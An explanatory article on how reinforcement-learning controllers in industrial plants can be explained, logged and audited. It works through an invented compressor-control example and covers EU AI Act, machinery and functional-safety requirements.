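# Explaining reinforcement-learning control policies to auditors and regulators

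## Learned controllers in plants and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. Some industrial plants now use it to produce controllers, the programs that choose how hard a compressor runs, how far a valve opens or what temperature a reactor should hold. The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa (2025) reported that several such controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

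A learned controller is usually a neural network, and nobody wrote down the rule it follows. The people responsible for the plant's safety therefore need another way to account for the controller's behaviour. Many methods produce a post hoc explanation, which is made after training by a separate procedure that leaves the controller unchanged. Regulators have to decide whether such explanations are enough to judge safety by.

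### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

At each time step, the controller receives the state, a list of numbers describing the plant at that moment, and outputs an action. The plant then moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the result, with higher numbers for better results. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a process that has two measured quantities, temperature and concentration, and a controller that can change the flow of coolant or reactant. In the example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature from medium to low nine times in ten, and the tenth time a disturbance leaves it at medium. A fixed list of actions would go wrong after such a disturbance, so training aims to produce a policy, a function that gives an action for whatever state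 the plant has reached.

Rewards come step by step, but an action can cost something now and pay off later. A compressor that runs harder before a peak in demand uses electricity early and prevents a shortage. A value function handles the delay by estimating the return, the sum of future rewards, from a state s onwards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over the plant's random disturbances, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A companion function, Q(s, a), gives the return when the controller first takes action a and then follows its policy. The Q-learning algorithm corrects its estimates of Q after every step. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward just received is −1, the best action in the next state has a value of 12, and γ is 0.9. The target for the new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8. With a learning rate of 0.1,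 the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 9.98. Training repeats such corrections a very large number of times. Other algorithms adjust a policy network directly and use the value function as a guide, so only the policy has to run in the plant after training. An auditor who wants the value estimates must then ask the developer for them.

The reward function is where safety enters training, and it enters as a price. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for the compressed-air system of a tool factory, with three 30 kW compressors and about 5 m³ of storage. Their reward is

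R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching)

that is, the cost of electricity, a penalty for excess pressure, and a penalty for switching a fixed-speed compressor on and off too often. The pressure penalty is α · max(0, p/p_ref − 1), so a tank pressure p that lies 1% above the reference p_ref costs 0.01α. If α is small beside the switching penalty, a policy scores better by letting the pressure run high than by stopping a compressor once too often. Bezold and colleagues settled the weights by trial. The formula as published also has no term for pressure that is too low. A policy that maximised it literally would leave the compressors off, so presumably the simulator enforced a lower limit in some other way.

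Some methods treat limits as constraints instead of penalizing violations in the reward. The standard framework for this usually enforces them only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a tank that is at 7.6 bar half the time and 8.2 bar the other half averages 7.9 bar, so it meets an 8 bar limit on average but exceeds it half the time.

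Training starts from an arbitrary policy, so a live plant is a bad place to do it. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) advise against training directly on power plants and vehicles, and use previously recorded data instead. Bezold and colleagues used a simulator. They took measurements from the factory every five seconds for about two weeks, fitted a model based on the ideal gas law, and trained the policy entirely inside that model. They then tested the policy on the recorded demand. On a representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller and kept the pressure under 8 bar. One day is weak evidence of safety, and they leave longer trials to later work.

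Errors in a simulator pass into the policy. Engineers can vary the disturbances during training so that the policy copes with a range of them, but this will not reveal a leak or a sticking valve that the simulator's equations leave out. Bloor and colleagues call this structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the model describes the real plant.

### Why a neural network cannot be read like a PID loop

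The usual controller in industry is the PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It takes the error e, the gap between the desired value (the setpoint) and the measured one, and computes

u = k_P · e + k_I · ∫e dt + k_D · de/dt

The three constants, called gains, set how strongly the output u responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. If the pressure is 0.2 bar below its setpoint and k_P is 0.5 per bar, the proportional term adds 0.1 to the output. An error of that size always adds the same amount, whatever the operating pressure. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers had this structure. This structure is still the predominant one in chemical plants, according to *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning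 of Chemical Processes* (2026).

A small neural network, by comparison, might have two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The network has 4,417 adjustable numbers, and none of them alone sets how strongly it responds to pressure. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *TalkToAgent* that an engineer can make a PID loop more aggressive or more conservative by changing its gains, whereas a learned policy has no explicit parameters for this.

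Anyone who holds the weights of a deterministic policy can compute its action for any state, exactly and as often as they like. If the network has an internal memory, as the one Bezold and colleagues trained does, that memory counts as part of the state. But the network lacks a short description that holds for all states. A PID controller has such a description in its three gains, which determine its response to any error signal. Computing a network's actions at a thousand states still doesn't show what it does at the states in between.

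I would not want to overstate the contrast, and neither do

Hein and colleagues needed repeated simulation runs to tune PID controllers for balancing a pole on a moving cart. A PID controller's gains describe how it responds to an error, but not how the plant responds to the controller, so engineers have to test the plant's response even when they can read every parameter. Engineers look to reinforcement learning because PID control is linear, treats errors above and below the setpoint alike, and cannot plan ahead.

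### Where the controller sits in a plant

Sensors measure pressures, temperatures and flows, and the control system passes the readings to the learned policy. The policy often works at a supervisory level, choosing setpoints that lower control loops then try to reach. In the tool factory's design, for instance, the policy outputs a setpoint for each compressor, and subordinate controllers carry it out. Other designs let the policy adjust the gains of a PID loop or move a valve directly. The policy's level matters to an auditor because equipment may not reach its setpoint. If the policy sets a load of 42% and the compressor delivers 60%, the fault lies below the policy, and no explanation of the policy will account for it.

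Protective layers are separate from the control system. Whatever the policy outputs, a pressure switch can cut the power to a compressor, and a relief valve opens against a spring when the pressure is high enough. Their value depends on this independence. If the switch reads the same sensor as the policy, a fault in that sensor can defeat both. A shield, which blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal safety rule, differs from these layers because it usually runs as software within the control system.

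Several parties handle the evidence about such a controller. The developer trains the policy and holds the reward function, the simulator and the training records. The plant operator, meaning the company rather than the person at the console, holds the operating records and is responsible for safety on site. An auditor examines the evidence on behalf of the operator or an authority. The regulator is the public body that can permit, restrict or stop operation. Access to the controller decreases from developer to regulator. The developer can query the network at any state, while the regulator may have only a written report with a few charts, often from a developer with an interest in approval.

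### An example controller

The following controller is invented, and simple enough to check by hand. One compressor fills one tank. The policy has two inputs: the tank pressure p in bar, and the forecast demand d, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for the highest demand the plant expects. Its output u is the compressor's load, from 0 (idle) to 1 (full). The pressure limit is 8 bar. In almost every state the policy computes

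u = 0.5 − (p − 7.5) + 0.4(d − 0.5)

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At 7.5 bar and a demand of 0.5 the compressor runs at half load. Every extra 0.1 bar takes 0.1 off the load, and every extra 0.1 of forecast demand adds 0.04. At p = 7.7 and d = 0.8,

u = 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.42

which is sensible: the tank is fairly full, so the load falls below half, though not by much, because demand is about to be high.

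Training also left a defect in the policy. Whenever p is above 7.9 and d is above 0.95, it outputs u = 1. At p = 7.95 and d = 0.97, the ordinary formula would give 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.188 = 0.238, about a quarter of full load. The policy sets full load instead, with the tank 0.05 bar below its limit.

The pressure may hold if consumers draw as much air as the forecast predicts, but if the forecast is too high, the surplus goes into the tank. Bezold and colleagues' simulator updates the pressure by adding ΔV · p/V, where ΔV is the net volume of air added in one step and V is the storage volume. With a storage volume of 5 m³ and an assumed surplus of 0.01 m³ every five seconds, the pressure grows by 0.2% a step, to 7.966, 7.982, 7.998 and then 8.014, which puts the tank over its limit within twenty seconds. The ordinary formula would have reduced the load as the pressure climbed. The defect removes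 that correction, so the compressor stays at full load until the forecast drops to 0.95 or below, or a protective layer intervenes.

A defect like this could come from a simulator in which demand always matched the forecast, so that full load ahead of a peak never did any harm. It would also be easy to miss, because on a chart of pressures from 7 to 8 bar and demands from 0 to 1, the faulty corner takes up 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5% of the area. Suppose the policy is a neural network with thousands of weights whose outputs exactly match the formula. The auditor has only the network, but the reader also has the formula and can check any explanation of the controller against it.

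### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers published up to 2024 according to what their methods explain and how. A method may explain a single action, a sequence of states and actions, or the whole policy.

| Target | A question about the example controller | Works in the survey, by approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One action | Why a load of 0.42 at 7.7 bar? | 54 on the importance of inputs, 31 on expected outcomes |
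| A sequence | Why did the pressure pass 8 bar within twenty seconds? | 13 in all, 6 of them comparing the run with an alternative one |
| The whole policy | What load follows from each pressure and demand? | 88 on readable policies, 49 on readable descriptions of the task, 29 on summaries, 10 on visual analysis |

The middle row contains few works, which is a problem for accident investigation, because an incident is a sequence of events. The top row contains 54 works on the importance of inputs, but it is less useful to a plant than that count suggests. Of these works, 32 produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a decision, and most experiments with these maps used Atari video games. A plant's state is typically a list of named readings, so Shapley values, which divide an output among its inputs, are a better fit.

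Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations. Kim and colleagues, who work on a control problem with four connected water tanks, treat counterfactual explanations as a separate category, while Saulières puts them under actions or sequences, depending on what they explain. An auditor who receives a "counterfactual explanation" should therefore ask whether it describes a different state in which the controller would have acted differently, or what would have happened to the plant after a different action.

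The other half of the classification, how a method explains, separates policies that people can read from explanations added afterwards. Of the 88 works on readable policies, 54 present methods that learn a policy directly as rules, a decision tree, an equation or a similar form. The other 34 present methods that train a surrogate, a simpler policy that imitates the original. The two kinds of policy can look identical when written out, but only the directly learned one runs the plant. An auditor who reads a surrogate is reading an imitation of the network that is still in control, and the imitation may leave out the conditions where the network goes wrong.

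Hein and colleagues tried to make policies readable by learning them directly as equations and as fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules that apply by degrees. One equation, learned from recordings of people operating a physical cart and pole, balanced the pole on the first attempt. But their method searches within a class of models they have already declared interpretable, which doesn't test whether engineers understand the result. They also warn that fuzzy rules tend to become unreadable when the state has many features, because every rule includes all of them by default. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), experts design an operating recipe and its PID loops, and learning only adjusts their parameters to the current state. An engineer can read the recipe at any moment, though the function that picks the parameters may still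 be opaque.

Whether an explanation can expose the defect in the example controller depends on the explanation's target. At 7.7 bar, a correct explanation of the action is that the pressure took 0.2 off the load and the forecast added 0.12. This does not reveal the defect, because the defect played no part in that action. An explanation of a recorded sequence can reveal the defect only if the run entered the faulty region. An explanation of the whole policy could cover that region in advance, if whoever produced it checked states with a pressure above 7.9 bar and a forecast above 0.95.

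## What a regulator needs to establish

A regulator needs to know which question an explanation of a learned controller answers. The legal duties and engineering standards for such controllers fit fairly well under five questions that an auditor can ask about any learned policy.

1. What ran, and what did it do? The answer is a record. For example, a certain version of the policy received a pressure of 7.95 bar and a forecast of 0.97, and output a load of 1.
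2. Why did it take this action? The answer names whatever led the policy to choose full load over a quarter load.
3. How will it act in other states? The answer covers states the plant has not yet reached, such as the corner above 7.9 bar and 0.95 where the example controller is defective.
4. Can it break a safety limit? The answer concerns the plant as well as the policy, because the pressure also depends on how much air the consumers draw and whether the relief valve opens.
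5. What caused a given incident? If the tank passed 8 bar, the cause could be the defect, a wrong forecast, a stuck pressure switch or some combination of them.

These questions need very different amounts of evidence. A single run in which the pressure exceeds 8 bar proves that the controller can break the limit. Proving that it can't, which is what permission to operate mostly depends on, requires evidence that covers every state the plant can reach.

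Some of the requirements below are law, and others come from standards or guidance. Standards bind a plant only where a law, permit or contract refers to them. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but applicants are not obliged to follow it.

### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

Most duties in the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. The deployer is usually the plant operator.

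A plant controller can be high-risk by two routes. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or pressure equipment, that other EU laws regulate and require an outside body to assess. It can also be a safety component in critical infrastructure, which the Austrian regulator RTR lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes this second route as a "narrow gateway". Refineries, chemical plants and factories are not on RTR's list, so Bezold and colleagues' compressed-air system would fall outside the infrastructure route, but a compressor station that feeds a public gas network could fall inside it.

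Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which lawmakers redefined in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such dangers. AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

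Suppose the example compressor feeds a gas network, and its developer declares that the policy exists only to save electricity. The exemption for optimisation would seem to apply, but the defect can raise the tank's pressure above 8 bar. The developer would probably reply that the relief valve makes this harmless.

Some of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support the developer. A system that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not a safety component, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A system that forecasts electricity demand is not one either, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. But neither system operates equipment. The example closest to a learned compressor controller is a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic. It does operate equipment, and the Commission counts it as a safety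 component.

Another of the Commission's examples suggests that the controller is not a safety component. The Commission counts a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, comparing it to an emergency button, because the bridge can operate without it. A compressor can't operate without some controller. *Recital 55* of the Act also describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, which seems to fit a pressure trip better than the controller that runs the compressor. Whether the example controller counts as a safety component remains unclear, and the Commission's page refers to guidelines that are still in draft.

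Whether the controller is a safety component depends partly on whether its failure could hurt anyone, and the provider answers that question before any of the Act's documentation duties apply. The Act separately exempts systems that are listed as high-risk but pose no significant risk. A provider who relies on that exemption must document its assessment, which authorities can request. That duty doesn't appear to cover a provider who concludes that the controller was never a safety component, but an auditor should still ask for the reasoning.

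### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex lists as in force, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. As of October 2026, no plant has to meet these duties. Parliament and Council signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. According to its recitals, the reasons for the delay were late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

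Controllers already in service get a longer exemption. The Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A policy that a private gas company installs in November 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for years outside the Act. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. The transitional rule doesn't mention retraining. Whether retraining counts as a change of design matters a great deal for learned controllers, because a policy with the same architecture and new weights can behave quite differently.

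### What the Act requires of a high-risk controller

Article 11 requires technical documentation that gives authorities clear and comprehensive information for assessing compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise, and dated and signed test reports. For a learned controller, "what the system is designed to optimise" almost certainly means the reward function. An auditor who could see the reward function could spot gaps such as the missing low-pressure term in Bezold and colleagues' formula. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years.

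The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to allow automatic recording of events throughout its life. The logs must help identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it prescribes no fields for a plant log. An auditor needs every input the policy received to recompute an action, but a developer could argue that logging alarms and setpoint changes is enough.

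Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a plant with seasonal demand. If the example controller enters its faulty operating region only during the January peak, a log covering only the previous six months will not include the fault by the following September.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13 doesn't specify how to produce this information or how accurate it must be. It also covers what the plant operator needs, and a regulator deciding whether to permit the controller may need different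 information.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. This article, too, mentions interpretation tools as an example of what the provider should take into account. For the example controller, such tools would be nearly useless during an incident, because few operators could read a chart of input contributions and react in the twenty seconds before the tank passes its limit. People can use the chart before the peak or after the incident, but in between an automatic trip has to stop the system.

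Two further articles are relevant to whether the controller can break a safety limit. Article 9 requires a risk management process that includes tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the provider sets beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Neither article requires proof that the pressure will stay below 8 bar or allows an explanation to replace tests.

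The Act contains a right to an explanation, but it does not cover plant control. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The article excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which is critical infrastructure. Even without the exclusion, setting a compressor's load would hardly count as a decision about a person.

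Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that the right to an explanation has applied to the systems it covers since 2 August 2026, but the logs and documentation that could support an explanation become mandatory only in December 2027. Even if the dates matched, a duty to explain would still have a weakness, because the party giving the explanation often has an interest in the outcome.

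### Access to the controller and duties after an incident

For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside scrutiny therefore depends largely on the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. They can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

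It is odd to restrict access to source code in this case, because the program that runs a small neural network may be only a page long and would be the same for a safe policy and a dangerous one. The two policies differ in their trained weights, which Article 74 doesn't mention separately. The EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also applies and covers access to embedded software where an authority needs it to assess compliance, which probably includes the weights. With the weights, an authority can choose which states to check instead of relying on the developer's selection, and so begin to learn how the controller will act in other states.

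Article 73 requires the provider to notify the authorities and investigate after a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must generally notify the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within two days for such a disruption. Before informing them, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which for a learned controller would rule out retraining the policy.

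The duty to notify depends on a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. No article of the Act explains how to establish the link, and Mahale shows that the choice of method can change the answer. The paper tests attribution methods for software agents built on language models, using an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves information, a later step usually acts on it, and the other two have no effect on the outcome. Attributing the outcome to the last step able to change it identified the acting step in all 60 runs. Attributing it to the step whose own choice made the largest difference identified the retrieval step in 52 of them. Mahale considers both answers defensible because the methods address different questions, and finds nothing in the records required by the Act that would show which question a provider had in mind.

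The figure of 52 in 60 comes from that invented chain, but the same ambiguity arises in real plants. After an overpressure, one report could attribute it to the policy's command for full load, and another to the forecast that prompted the command. Both could be accurate. An auditor should require the report to state what it compared the incident with, such as the same run with a correct forecast or the same forecast with a different policy.

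### Machinery law

An air compressor is also machinery, and the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, has its own recording duties. It applies from 20 January 2027, almost a year before the AI Act's first high-risk duties. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must allow data to be recorded on the safety-related decision process of software that performs a safety function, and the data must remain available for one year. A separate rule requires a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine enters the market, which must be available for five years after each upload. Both records are meant to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine conforms.

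In some respects this rule suits an auditor better than the AI Act's logging rule, since it refers directly to safety decisions and software versions. But it concerns software that performs a safety function, so a learned policy that only sets the compressor's load, with a separate pressure switch for protection, may fall outside it. The term "self-evolving" is also a difficulty, because a policy that stopped learning before installation arguably doesn't evolve, although machine learning produced it.

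In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on documentation, logging, transparency, oversight, incident reporting and some other matters. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission does not have to carry over the Act's article on access to data and source code, so authorities will rely on machinery law and general market surveillance law for that access.

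Pressure equipment stayed in Section A. Learned safety components of a compressor and of the tank beside it can therefore come under different rules. A compressor in a gas network could still come under the AI Act by the infrastructure route.

### Functional-safety standards

Engineers who design protective systems work mainly from functional-safety standards, which predate learned controllers. The general standard, IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 pressure trip that rarely has to act may fail between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten.

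A table of software techniques in IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. People sometimes cite this as a ban on AI in safety functions, but the entry covers only AI that corrects faults in a running system, and a developer can still use a technique marked this way by justifying it to the assessor. The larger obstacle for a neural network is the standard's development process, in which engineers derive a design from a specification, write code from the design, and verify each stage against the previous one. A trained network has no such path from a requirement like "stay below 8 bar" to any particular weight.

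IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries and is the more relevant standard for a plant. It separates the basic process control system, where a learned policy would normally sit, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when control fails. The standard limits how much a safety analysis may rely on the basic controller. Unless that controller itself meets the standard, the analysis may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years). The standard has no specific rules for machine learning and doesn't require anyone to explain the basic controller.

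Suppose the example controller enters conditions where its policy is defective once a week, and the forecast is too high one time in ten. The pressure trip then has to act about five times a year, roughly sixty times as often as the lowest rate the standard allows an analyst to assume. A trip judged adequate at the assumed rate may therefore be inadequate, and an analyst can't correct the estimate without knowing how the policy acts in those conditions.

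ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety, and classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. A network that replaced the pressure trip and made its decisions automatically would be at usage level A1. The example controller only runs the compressor, but it can make the trip act more often, so it is at level C even if its developer describes it as a tool for saving energy. It would be at level D if segregation and limits on its behaviour prevented any effect on the safety function.

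The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reach the required properties, and no adequate set of methods is known for Class III. Transparency and explainability are among the properties the report discusses, but as a technical report it contains no binding requirements, and it sets no threshold for an acceptable explanation. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is intended to contain requirements.

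### Nuclear and aviation guidance

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission issued *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to build on existing nuclear safety engineering, and to consider both the consequences of an AI failure and how autonomous the system is. They also discuss system architecture, human factors, managing the AI throughout its life, and documentation. The paper's principles are not binding, and it does not set a test that an explanation must pass.

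Also in 2024, the Southwest Research Institute reviewed the US commission's regulatory guides for places where they don't fit AI. One problem was that some guides were written on the assumption that a human would carry out an action. A process plant's procedures could easily contain the same assumption, for instance where a pressure alarm is designed for an operator who is already watching the compressor.

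In the second issue of its *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and at the right time. Applicants should identify who needs explanations, what each group needs to know and which methods will provide it. An engineer checking the system during development needs different information from a pilot using it. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the range for which its performance has been established, and record enough data to explain its behaviour after an event.

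EASA's 2024 guidance is the most useful of the guidance documents for a plant auditor because it treats explanations for development, operation and investigation separately. Monitoring the input range would also suit the example controller, provided somebody had examined the corner above 7.9 bar before including it in the range. But the guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA has since started turning it into formal specifications, and put a proposal out for consultation in November 2025. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission must also take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

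### Requirements and evidence for each question

The AI Act entries in the table assume that a controller counts as high-risk, and they apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

| Question | Requirement | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What ran, and what did it do? | Law: event logs for at least six months (AI Act); safety decisions for one year and software versions for five (Machinery Regulation, where it applies) | Logs and version records |
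| Why did it take this action? | Law: output that the plant operator can interpret; the right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure. Guidance: explanations suited to each group of users (EASA) | Instructions for use, with information that helps to explain outputs "where applicable"; no set method or accuracy |
| How will it act in other states? | Law: documentation of logic, design choices and tests (AI Act). Guidance: monitoring of the input range (EASA) | Design description and signed test reports; no explanation of the whole policy |
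| Can it break a safety limit? | Law: risk management and robustness (AI Act). Standard: separate protection and limited reliance on the controller (IEC 61511) | Hazard analysis, test results and failure rates; no explanation |
| What caused a given incident? | Law: notification and investigation of serious incidents (AI Act). Guidance: data recorded for use after an event (EASA) | Incident report, logs and an unaltered system; a causal link, with no set method for finding it |

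## Recording what the controller did and checking the record

Explaining a controller's action requires a record of the action and the inputs that led to it. The AI Act will require event logs but does not specify which fields a plant's logs must contain, so the developer and the plant operator have to choose them. Inputs that are not recorded at the time usually cannot be recovered.

An auditor also has to check the record. A hash chain can reveal whether somebody has altered it, and replaying the recorded inputs through the stored policy tests whether the policy produces the recorded actions.

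### The fields of a record

Suppose the plant has added two pieces of software around the example controller. One averages the last three pressure readings and passes the average to the policy. The other holds the load at 0.6 or below whenever the averaged pressure is above 7.9 bar. A record from this plant could contain the following fields.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
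| Number and time | 12,961 at 18:00:00 | Whether records are missing, and how they line up with alarms |
| Raw inputs | 7.96 bar, forecast 0.97 | Whether the sensor agrees with other instruments |
| Processed inputs | 7.93 bar, forecast 0.97 | What the policy received |
| Policy version and hash | Version 14, 32-byte hash | Which set of weights ran |
| Proposed load | 1.00 | What the policy chose |
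| Limit applied | At most 0.60 above 7.9 bar | Whether other software changed the proposal |
| Operator override | None | Whether a person replaced the action |
| Command sent | 0.60 | What the compressor received |
| Plant response | Load 0.59, then 7.97 bar | Whether the equipment followed the command |

A controller that logs every five seconds produces 17,280 records a day. If a day's log has only 17,270, it is missing 50 seconds, which is long enough for the tank to pass its limit. The log's timestamps should come from the same clock that the alarms and protective layers use. If the controller's clock is ten seconds ahead of theirs, the log can place a pressure alarm before the command that caused it.

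An auditor can reach different conclusions from raw and processed inputs. Five seconds before the record above, the last three readings were 7.81, 7.88 and 7.95 bar, and the policy received their average, 7.88. With a forecast of 0.97, it proposed a load of 0.308. An auditor who had only the raw reading of 7.95 would calculate a load of 1 and conclude that the log was wrong. With only the average, the auditor couldn't tell that the tank was already above 7.9 bar.

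A hash of the policy's weights identifies the policy more reliably than a version number, which is typed by hand and can be the same for two different sets of weights. A hash function turns a file into a short number of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The auditor can hash a deposited copy of the policy and compare the result with the hash in the log. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the AI Act points towards some proof of this kind for a model's version but doesn't define it.

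The developer has to decide exactly what goes into the hash. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, describes an early log format that hashed a descriptive label along with the training data, so identical training runs got different hashes. A plant could make the opposite mistake by hashing the weights but not the averaging and limit settings, which also affect the command.

The override field should identify the operator, the load they chose, and when they took and returned control. Repeated overrides under similar conditions are a reason to examine the policy's behavior in those conditions. Recording the plant's response lets auditors distinguish faults in the policy from faults in the equipment that carries out its commands.

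### Why the log must separate the proposal from the command

In the example record, the policy proposed full load and the limit reduced it to 0.6. If the log contained only the command, an auditor might think the policy a little aggressive and miss the defect that the proposal reveals. The defect matters even though the limit worked, because the plant may later relax the limit, or another plant may install the policy without it.

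Overrides cause the same confusion. If an operator stops the compressor just in time, a log of only the final commands makes it look as if the policy stopped it. Recording the policy's output separately from the final command also matters for explanations, because a method that analyses the policy can explain its output of 1 but not the 0.6 that the limit produced.

*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the intermediate steps help. Its simulated controller guides a needle to a target beneath the retina. The controller learned by imitating an expert rather than by reinforcement learning, but fixed rules modify its output much as a limit does in a plant. For instance, once the needle is in line with the target, the rules remove all sideways and turning motion, and near the target they also restrict forward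 motion.

Their log stores the raw and scaled observations, the phase of the operation, the network's proposal, the proposal after a first adjustment, the action after the rules were applied, and the physical command. To test the log, they introduced one rule violation into each of 2,496 cases and tried to locate it. They located none of the violations from outcomes alone, 44.2% from the final action, and all of them from the full trace. The violations were artificial and came one at a time, so real faults would probably be harder to find.

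### The size of a log

A record for the example controller fits into 192 bytes. Two hashes, one for the policy and one for the previous record, take up 64 bytes. The remaining 128 bytes hold sixteen numbers of eight bytes each, enough for the other fields in the table if codes stand for operators and limits. The total is then

17,280 × 192 = 3,317,760 bytes a day,

or about 3.3 MB a day and 1.2 GB a year. Ten years would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage costs hardly justify deleting the log after the six-month legal minimum.

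Larger inputs need more space. The controller in You et al. receives 48 numbers at each step, which would take 384 bytes at the same precision. But recording less often to save space is risky. If the policy acts every five seconds and the log keeps one record a minute, eleven out of twelve actions are missing, and the pressure in the example tank can rise from 7.95 bar to over 8 bar between records.

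### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to the one before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ rₜ)

Here rₜ is the content of record t, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two items end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value. The program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks such a log by recomputing every hash and reporting the position of the first mismatch.

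Suppose someone changes the proposed load in record 12,961 from 1.00 to 0.24. The hash of that record no longer matches the one stored in record 12,962. To hide the change, they would have to recompute that hash and the hashes of the 4,319 records that follow on the same day, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. *CLQT* (2026), which uses a hash chain to record simulated investment decisions, therefore claims no protection against someone who replaces and recomputes the whole log. Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for screen sharing, accepts a log that is missing its last records, and even an empty log.

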